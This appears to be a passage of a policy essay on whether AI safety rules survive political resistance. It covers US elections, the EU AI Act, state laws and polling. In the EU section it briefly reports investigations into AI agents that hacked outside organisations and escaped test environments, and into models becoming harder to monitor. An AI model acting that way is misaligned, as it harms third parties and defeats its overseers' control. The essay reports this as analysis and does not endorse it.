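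In early 2025, this strategy seemed to be working. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) identified 32 Republican representatives who might resist full repeal. Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* judged that the law would probably survive for the time being.

In May the House passed, by a single vote, a bill that cut many of the clean energy credits. Thirteen Republicans voted for it while urging the Senate to soften it, according to Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025). Any one of them could have stopped it that day by voting no. The Spokesman-Review reported that Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain most from the credit for manufacturers, and that all 17 supported the bill.

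Voters put little pressure on politicians to keep clean energy incentives. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* describes research by Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, who found that counties with new clean energy factories were no more likely than similar counties to support the Democrats in 2024. They also interviewed people near two battery plants. The one in Kentucky was expected to bring one job for every 22 residents of its county. People liked the jobs, but most local leaders thought the plants would go ahead without federal help. One group told them, "No taking away incentives is going to change that." In December 2025, Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

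Residents who disliked the projects already lived near the plants, but many of the future workers did not. In Marshall, Michigan, three candidates who campaigned against local officials' support for the plant there won seats on the township board. No local officials had power over the Kentucky site, so its opponents had nobody to vote out. This fits Patashnik's point that a backlash needs an opportunity.

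Most people also didn't connect the projects with the law. Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) found in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* that living near a project made people more aware of it but no more likely to credit President Biden. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that 49% of respondents overall gave their governor at least some credit and 41% gave Biden some. Even owning the technology may not change people's politics. *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes* followed households in Germany, Switzerland and the UK and found that getting solar panels did not affect residents' party loyalty or trust in government.

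The final bill cut short the credits for wind and solar but largely kept those for nuclear and carbon capture, which had allies among utilities and oil companies. Companies with friends in the governing party could still defend their credits. An AI safety law would need defenders like these in both parties, because beneficiaries in a politician's district aren't enough if the politician's party has decided to repeal the law.

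The European carbon market may have had an easier start partly because no major party had built its identity around abolishing it. Brown University's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* summarises an essay in which Patashnik notes that scholars developed the theory of policy feedback when American parties were much less polarised. The theory may therefore be too optimistic about new American laws.

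### What happened to bank regulation after the crisis?

In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of the rules to banks with more than $100 billion. Seventeen members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for the change.

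Ten years after the worst of the crisis, most voters had stopped thinking about bank supervision, but mid-sized banks were still paying for it every year. The bill's supporters talked a lot about small community banks, which were easier to sympathise with than a bank with $200 billion in assets.

Dodd-Frank created many compliance jobs, but most were at the banks. Employees are unlikely to lobby against their employer's request for lighter rules. Safety teams inside AI companies would be in the same position, while outside auditors would be freer to object.

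The change weakened Dodd-Frank but left most of it in force, and it may still have done harm. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers but also found that looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed. An AI law passed after an accident could weaken in the same way once the public forgets the accident, particularly if its threshold is a single number that legislators can raise.

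### AI money in the 2026 elections

Some opponents of AI regulation organised before most of the rules took effect. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (American groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give the money to candidates), began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

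A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on frontier models and was running for Congress. Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him in the Democratic primary as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat therefore did not give the nomination to an opponent of AI laws.

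The table covers eight races in which one or both sides spent money. The sums come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Counts differ slightly, and White puts the South Carolina figure at $4.1 million.

| Race | Spending by the light-regulation side | Spending by the pro-safety side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New York 12th, Democratic primary** | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
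| **South Carolina, Senate** | $4.8 million for Graham (R), partly from a group that promotes data centres | None reported | Graham lost |
| **Montana 1st** | $590,000 for Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded |
| **North Carolina 1st** | $509,000 for Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
| **Florida 25th** | $260,000 for Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
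| **Colorado 8th** | None reported | $600,000 against Evans (R) and $977,000 for Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| **Alabama 2nd** | None reported | $960,000 for Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| **Nebraska, Senate** | None reported | $274,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The light-regulation side got the result it wanted in two of its five races, and the pro-safety side in three of its six. Party explains the results better than AI money does. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Republicans lost six of the seven general election races, whichever side had supported them, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress.

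The results therefore don't show that voters want AI safety laws. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", but voters can be angry about data centres without supporting tests for AI models. Still, industry money did not make it safe for politicians to oppose AI rules. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

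A super PAC can also influence legislators it never targets, because they fear being targeted. Crypto companies developed this approach, and AI companies copied it. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that the main crypto network has made itself look stronger by backing candidates almost certain to win. Its side won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. It had just over $20 million left after the election, enough for two more fights like the one over Bores.

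### Who would defend an AI safety rule?

Companies that audit or test AI models have the clearest reason to defend a rule, because it brings them customers. But a law that covers only frontier developers would give them few customers. To use invented prices, if eight developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the industry would earn $40 million, less than half of what Leading the Future started with. If 10,000 businesses that use AI each paid $20,000, it would earn $200 million, but the rule would have many more potential opponents. Auditors also depend on the companies they examine, so they may defend the audit requirement more firmly than they defend strict audits.

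Insurers would benefit most from incident reporting. An insurer can require its own customers to test their models, but it can't make other companies report their accidents, and it needs that information to set prices. But it might instead exclude AI accidents from its policies, and then it would have little reason to care about a reporting law.

Government testing institutes gain expertise that ministers may be reluctant to lose. But the institutes depend on those ministers for their budgets, and civil servants can't run a political campaign. Australia's clean energy bodies needed support in the Senate, and a testing institute would also need support from legislators.

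Unions and child-safety groups have members, local branches and lobbying experience, which most AI safety organisations lack. Unions have good reason to defend rules on using AI to hire and monitor workers. Child-safety groups can bring parents to a hearing to describe how a chatbot harmed their child, which makes the benefit of a rule much easier to see. Neither has much reason to spend time defending rules that require testing AI models for biological weapons risks.

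A legislature could put several of these rules in one law, so that opponents of the weapons tests would also have to attack protections for children. This might not protect the tests, though, because Congress removed the unpopular parts of the American health care law and left the popular ones alone.

Developers that already comply with a rule may be its most powerful defenders but also its least reliable. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", yet 15 months later the company was lobbying against California's SB 1047, an early bill on frontier models. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

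A developer that wants a single standard may defend a national law against repeal but also want that law to block stricter state laws. Leading the Future wants a national standard to override those state laws, so its support for one doesn't make it a defender of safety rules.

The other worry is that large developers will defend a rule because it keeps rivals out. In the example at the start of this section, the developer supports the testing law only because the law protects $12 million of its profits. Rules like that could leave users with fewer choices and higher prices. AI Now also objects that companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI helped American and British institutes set safety standards, which gives the industry a chance to pick tests that suit it.

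Exempting small companies reduces the danger to competition, but it also gives large developers less reason to defend the law. If a new rival doesn't have to pay for testing, the law doesn't protect the established developer from that rival, and the established developer would be better off without it. A government that exempts small companies would therefore need to find other defenders for the law.

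### Which requirements would gain defenders?

Rules that require regular audits by outside companies are the most likely to create lasting defenders, because the auditors' income depends on them. These defenders would emerge faster if the law also covered businesses that use AI in sensitive areas, though that would create more opponents too. The auditors would be safer allies if a public body chose them and set their fees, since they would have less reason to please the developers.

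Incident reporting would probably gain a few moderately strong defenders, such as insurers and researchers who use the data, and it costs too little to provoke much opposition. A duty to publish a safety policy creates almost no jobs or investments outside the developer. It may last because nobody cares enough to attack it, but few people would object if a legislature weakened it.

Whether a monitoring requirement creates defenders could depend on who builds the software. If developers buy it from specialist companies, those companies will want the requirement to continue. If developers build their own, as OpenAI did, they can cut the cost as soon as the law allows.

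Rules that require models to refuse certain requests would mostly create opponents. Users whose requests fail notice immediately, while the people the refusals protect don't know that they are the ones protected. A rule requiring approval before release would have a regulator to defend it, and companies whose models had already passed might like the barrier to newcomers, but every company still waiting for approval would have a reason to fight it.

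A limit on training would have the fewest defenders of any of these rules. It prevents companies from building something, so they would make few investments that would lose value if it were repealed. The leading developer might like a limit that froze its advantage, but every rival trying to catch up would oppose it, and so would the companies that sell chips and electricity to all of them.

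## What has happened to AI safety rules that met resistance?

Since 2024, governments have abolished, postponed or weakened several AI rules, usually before any company had to comply. Other rules remained almost unchanged, and a few became stricter.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Bans on practices such as manipulative AI began in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, followed that August. Obligations for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Under these, a company whose AI helps decide who gets a job or a loan would have to manage the system's risks, keep records, let people oversee it and show that it met technical standards.

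In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in both the general-purpose duties and the high-risk obligations. The EU postponed the high-risk obligations, but the general-purpose duties started on time.

The main official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. The law firm Cooley reports that companies and national governments had complained about the pace. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that some countries were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules, and that these delays had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". Governments and standards bodies had therefore helped create the costs that justified the postponement.

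The European Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk obligations would have applied.

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk AI used on its own, as in hiring, credit or education** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
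| **High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and toys** | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| **Hidden marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale** | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| **Duties for general-purpose models** | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Enforcement of the general-purpose duties** | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| **Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse** | None | December 2026 |

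The postponement also widens a permanent exemption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk obligations won't apply to stand-alone systems already on the market in December 2027 unless their makers substantially modify them. Selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. If companies launched ten new hiring systems a month, to use an invented number, the 16-month delay would exempt 160 more. Many would probably lose the exemption in time because companies often redesign software, but a company could also avoid a useful update to stay exempt.

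Legislators also weakened some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Most AI in machinery will follow separate machinery rules. Some relief for small firms now extends to companies with up to 749 employees. But Parliament and national governments rejected a Commission proposal to let companies stop registering systems they had themselves judged not to be high-risk.

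The EU added some AI rules even as it retreated from others. Its new bans on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026 and apply even to systems already on sale. The victims of such images are easy to identify, and few companies would want to defend the products. By contrast, someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system may never learn that AI was involved.

Developers of general-purpose models must document how their models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. No American state places duties this heavy on frontier developers.

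The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can also fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The amendment gave the office new responsibilities, including supervising many AI products whose maker also built the underlying model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that if such a product keeps breaking the rules, the office can charge its maker up to 5% of average daily turnover.

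The AI Office began using its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

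In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Act may not cover all of these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some of the agents had escaped from test environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

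By late November the Commission was still asking both companies for details, including the number of incidents and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what developers say about themselves. The duties on general-purpose AI have survived intact, but the AI Office has yet to show that it will punish a large company for breaking them.

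### Federal rules in the United States

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government what they were training and to share the results of safety tests. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order because it "hinders AI innovation". Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Commerce Department's proposed rule on quarterly reports never took effect.

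Biden's reporting requirements were cheap and applied to very few companies, but this didn't protect them from being revoked. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without legislation, so opponents didn't have to persuade a majority in Congress that the requirements cost too much.

Only some of the rules on the federal government's own use of AI have survived. In 2020 the government told agencies to list their AI systems. In 2024 it also required them to tell people when AI affected them and to offer opt-outs, human review and appeals. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's replacement of April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals but dropped the notices and opt-outs. The paper also cites a review of 45 federal AI requirements, fewer than 40% of which could be verified as implemented from public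 records. Agencies may have carried out some of the others without publishing the evidence, but the figure suggests that many AI rules fail through neglect.

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a large tax and spending bill. Republican lawmakers proposed another block that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

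Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, but it can direct the Justice Department to sue, and the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing or enforcing such laws.

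The most serious attempt at a compromise came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes their draft, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year.

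House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's audits would have gone further than any state law on frontier models, but its freeze would have applied to those same laws. Congress had still not passed any preemption law by November 2026, according to Gaikwad and colleagues.

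By September 2026, members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI but were unlikely to do it quickly, McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President JD Vance praised the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) noted in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

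On 3 December a White House task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews following in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company could therefore miss a deadline without breaking the law.

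The White House has obtained a promise of outside audits from more companies than the rejected House draft named. But any of the six companies can leave, and each hires its own auditor. If the audits prove useful, they could give Congress a tested model for a law, though companies could also cite them to argue that no law is needed.

### California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Technology companies, investors and several Democratic members of Congress objected that the duties were vague and that the legal risk would drive developers out of California or stop them from publishing their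 models.

The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it judged models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety policy, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not limit the release of models. Anthropic, which had wavered over SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026.

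SB 53 also has much lower fines. If a violation led to serious harm, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $30 million for a model with $300 million of computing costs. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says she reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto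 the bill. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the lower house, negotiated a compromise.

Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The state senate had approved the amendments by 58 votes to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties now apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same threshold as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

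Some of New York's stricter provisions survived, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The state's financial regulator also gained broad power to write further rules for developers, so New York could strengthen the law without another vote in the legislature. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Using California's text lets a developer write one safety policy for both states. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says most of the amendments aligned the two laws. But unless California agreed to raise its standard, New York could match it only by lowering its own.

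The fines are small compared with what a developer could gain by breaking the law. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost a developer $75 million. If reporting an incident would cause such a delay, hiding it would save the developer far more than the $1 million it might pay in fines, though the risk to its reputation might still deter it. The EU, by contrast, could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million.

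### Colorado

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the first broad state law on AI in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. It required developers and the businesses that used their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those businesses also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

Critics complained that the law covered too much, burdened local businesses adopting AI and left them unsure how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). The law's duties would have applied to ordinary employers and lenders, unlike the duties on frontier developers. The governor, Jared Polis, had signed the law despite his doubts.

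The state first postponed the law from February to June 2026, which gave opponents time to go to court. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, challenged the law as unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Enterprise DNA, a training company, reports that a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the law was due to take effect, Polis signed a replacement.

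| | Colorado's 2024 Act | Its 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to take care to prevent discrimination** | Yes | No |
| **Yearly impact assessments** | Yes | No |
| **Risk-management programme** | Yes | No |
| **Disclosure and record-keeping** | Yes | Yes |
| **Who pays when several firms are at fault** | Any of them may owe the full amount | Each pays according to its share of the fault |
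| **Start** | June 2026, but never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

The table draws on ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. As an example of the change in liability, suppose an applicant loses $100,000 because of a faulty system and its developer is 20% to blame. The developer might have had to pay all $100,000 under the old rule but would owe $20,000 under the new one.

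Colorado's new, narrower law still requires companies to tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. xAI's lawsuit could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported that the replacement had broad support in both parties. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic leader in the state senate, was one of the new law's sponsors and had also sponsored the 2024 Act. Like Canada's Liberals, Colorado's Democrats dismantled their own policy. But Canada's charge had been in force for six years, while the only costs of Colorado's law had been preparation and legal fees.

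### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label some of what it produces. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care and lending, must manage its risks and let people oversee it. Developers of the largest models have separate safety duties. Start-ups complained that the definitions were vague and said they didn't have the staff to comply.

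South Korea's government kept the duties but promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the first fine could come no earlier than late January 2027. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Companies can use the grace period to learn the rules, but some may wait to see whether officials extend it. Unlike the EU's postponement, the grace period lets officials find problems with the duties while they are in force.

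### Which duties survived?

The table groups the rules by what they require. The ratings of the burden are rough judgements.

| Type of duty | Burden | Firms covered | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety policies and incident reports (California, New York)** | Light | About five to eight in California | In force in California; weakened in New York, where they start in January 2027 |
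| **Reports on training and tests (Biden's order)** | Light | No more than 15 | Revoked |
| **Managing large-scale risks (EU)** | Moderate | A small number of developers | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Outside audits by law (SB 1047, 2026 House draft)** | Moderate to heavy | A handful | Vetoed in California; rejected by House Democrats |
| **Outside audits by agreement (White House Accord)** | Moderate | Six | Due to start after 31 December, not binding |
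| **Bans on unreasonably risky releases (SB 1047, original RAISE Act)** | Heavy | A handful | Vetoed in California; removed in New York |
| **Telling people about AI (EU, Colorado, South Korea)** | Light | Many | In force in the EU and South Korea; due in January 2027 in Colorado |
| **Managing risks in hiring, lending and similar uses (EU, Colorado)** | Heavy | Many | Postponed in the EU; repealed in Colorado |

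The clearest evidence that lighter duties last longer comes from comparing duties within the same law or state. The EU and Colorado kept their requirements to tell people about AI while postponing or repealing the expensive assessments. In California, the same governor vetoed the heavier bill and signed the lighter one. These comparisons are more useful than comparing California with the EU, because much of the political setting stays the same.

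Cost does not always determine whether a rule survives. Its legal form and the party in power can matter more. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties even though they were light. Federal agencies no longer have to notify people about AI, while Colorado kept that duty. The EU's duties on the most advanced models are heavier than California's, yet legislators left them unchanged.

The evidence is less clear on whether covering fewer firms helps a rule survive. In July 2025, companies asked the EU to pause both sets of duties, and it postponed only the set that covered many firms. But those duties also lacked standards, while developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice to follow. In New York, a bill that covered very few companies still lost its most demanding provision. The evidence fits the idea that covering few firms may help a moderate duty survive but can't save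 a demanding one.

The rules that have survived are also very new. California's law has been in force for 11 months, and the AI Office has had its powers for four. Canada's consumer carbon charge lasted far longer than either period before the government ended it.

Light laws may also last because opponents won most of what they wanted before the laws passed. California's SB 53, for example, replaced a much stronger bill. If the two bills count as one policy, legislators weakened that policy before it took effect. SB 53's survival is therefore little evidence of whether a government could keep a law that requires audits or delays releases.

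The cases are not independent either. New York copied much of California's law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists Trump's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay among the signs of concern behind Colorado's change. EU bodies agreed on the delay only in the month Polis signed Colorado's new law, so the earlier proposal for a delay is more likely to have influenced Colorado. When one government weakens a rule, companies elsewhere can argue that a similar rule puts them at a disadvantage.

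### Did visible costs turn voters against these rules?

Voters seem to have played little part in weakening AI rules. Most of the rules changed before they applied, so they had not yet raised prices or delayed products. Voters can object that early, as Australians and Germans did to climate laws that had not yet cost them anything, but in those countries there were protests, hostile front pages or polls full of people who expected to lose money. The recorded complaints about AI rules, by contrast, are mostly about paperwork, vague definitions, legal risk and missing standards, which matter far more to companies than to their customers.

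In the United States, organised public pressure sometimes favoured AI rules. Unions and consumer groups helped to resist the House draft because it would have frozen state laws.

Companies and governments applied most of the pressure to weaken the rules. Large European firms asked for a pause, xAI sued Colorado, and the Trump administration attacked state laws. The Democratic governors of California, New York and Colorado vetoed or helped to weaken bills that Democratic legislatures had passed. In Australia and Canada, by contrast, the opposition party led the attack on carbon pricing. A governor has to worry about investment and jobs across a whole state, so a company that can credibly threaten to leave doesn't need many voters on its side.

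The carbon cases are therefore a limited guide to the first years of an AI rule. A rebate would not have helped Colorado's employers, who worried about assessments and lawsuits. Hiding the cost from the public would not have saved SB 1047 either, because its opponents were the companies that would have had to comply. Clearer definitions and finished standards might have helped more, at least with opponents who objected to the uncertainty and not to regulation itself.

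## Would voters turn against AI safety rules once they paid for them?

Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter AI rules. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

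Support is just as high when pollsters ask about rules directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,202 adults surveyed in the same week said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed AI development, and 9% said they should not. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that when Gallup asked a similar question in 2025, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, so someone thinking of a privacy law and someone thinking of a limit on training could have given the same answer.

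Support is weaker in some other countries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied randomly in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

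People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (roughly 56% against 44%). If each proposal's aim was assigned independently at random, about half the pairs had the same aim, and people chose the safety-first proposal in about 62% of the rest. The lead is clear but smaller than in the American polls, perhaps because both options were forms of regulation. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US and more modest in India. In China it was too small to rule out chance.

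*UK Compass* describes a survey in which 2,774 British adults chose safety over economic opportunity in six trade-offs, including child safety and access to health service data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and trust their governments the most to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### Is slower AI a cost?

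Gallup and Quinnipiac asked whether people would accept safety rules "even if" AI development slowed down, but most respondents may not have seen slower development as a drawback. Quinnipiac also found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People who want slower development would see it as a reason to support the rules.

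A better survey question would name something people want to keep. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The survey in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* offered a choice between strict regulation and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Change Research went further in April 2026, asking 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still chose the stricter rules.

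| Poll | What people might give up | For rules or caution | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026** | Faster AI development | 86% | 9% |
| **Gallup, in Vigers and Lall, 2025** | Faster AI development | 80% | 9% |
| **Fox News, in Balara, December 2025** | Speed in the race with countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| **Rutgers** | Innovation | 59% | 25% |
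| **Change Research, in Swartz, April 2026** | America's lead over China | More than half | Less than half |

More people choose the alternative when the question gives them a reason to. Only 9% wanted faster development for its own sake, but 25% wanted light regulation that would promote innovation. The polls also differ in other ways, so the table can't show exactly how much each cost reduces support.

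The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) better shows how much wording matters, because the same 1,007 likely voters answered every question. The survey asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation, 65% for required safety reviews when the alternative was voluntary ones, and 59% for national security testing of the most capable models. These figures may be too high, because the institute campaigns for AI safety rules and used an opt-in online panel.

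Falling behind China is the harm that opponents of AI rules mention most. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% agreed that staying ahead of China was important, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In an earlier poll, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that mentioning China reduced support for restrictions, though still only a minority favored rapid development. But voters wouldn't see a lost lead on their bills, and many doubt that America is ahead. In June 2026, 36% of Americans thought China was ahead in AI and only 12% thought America was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

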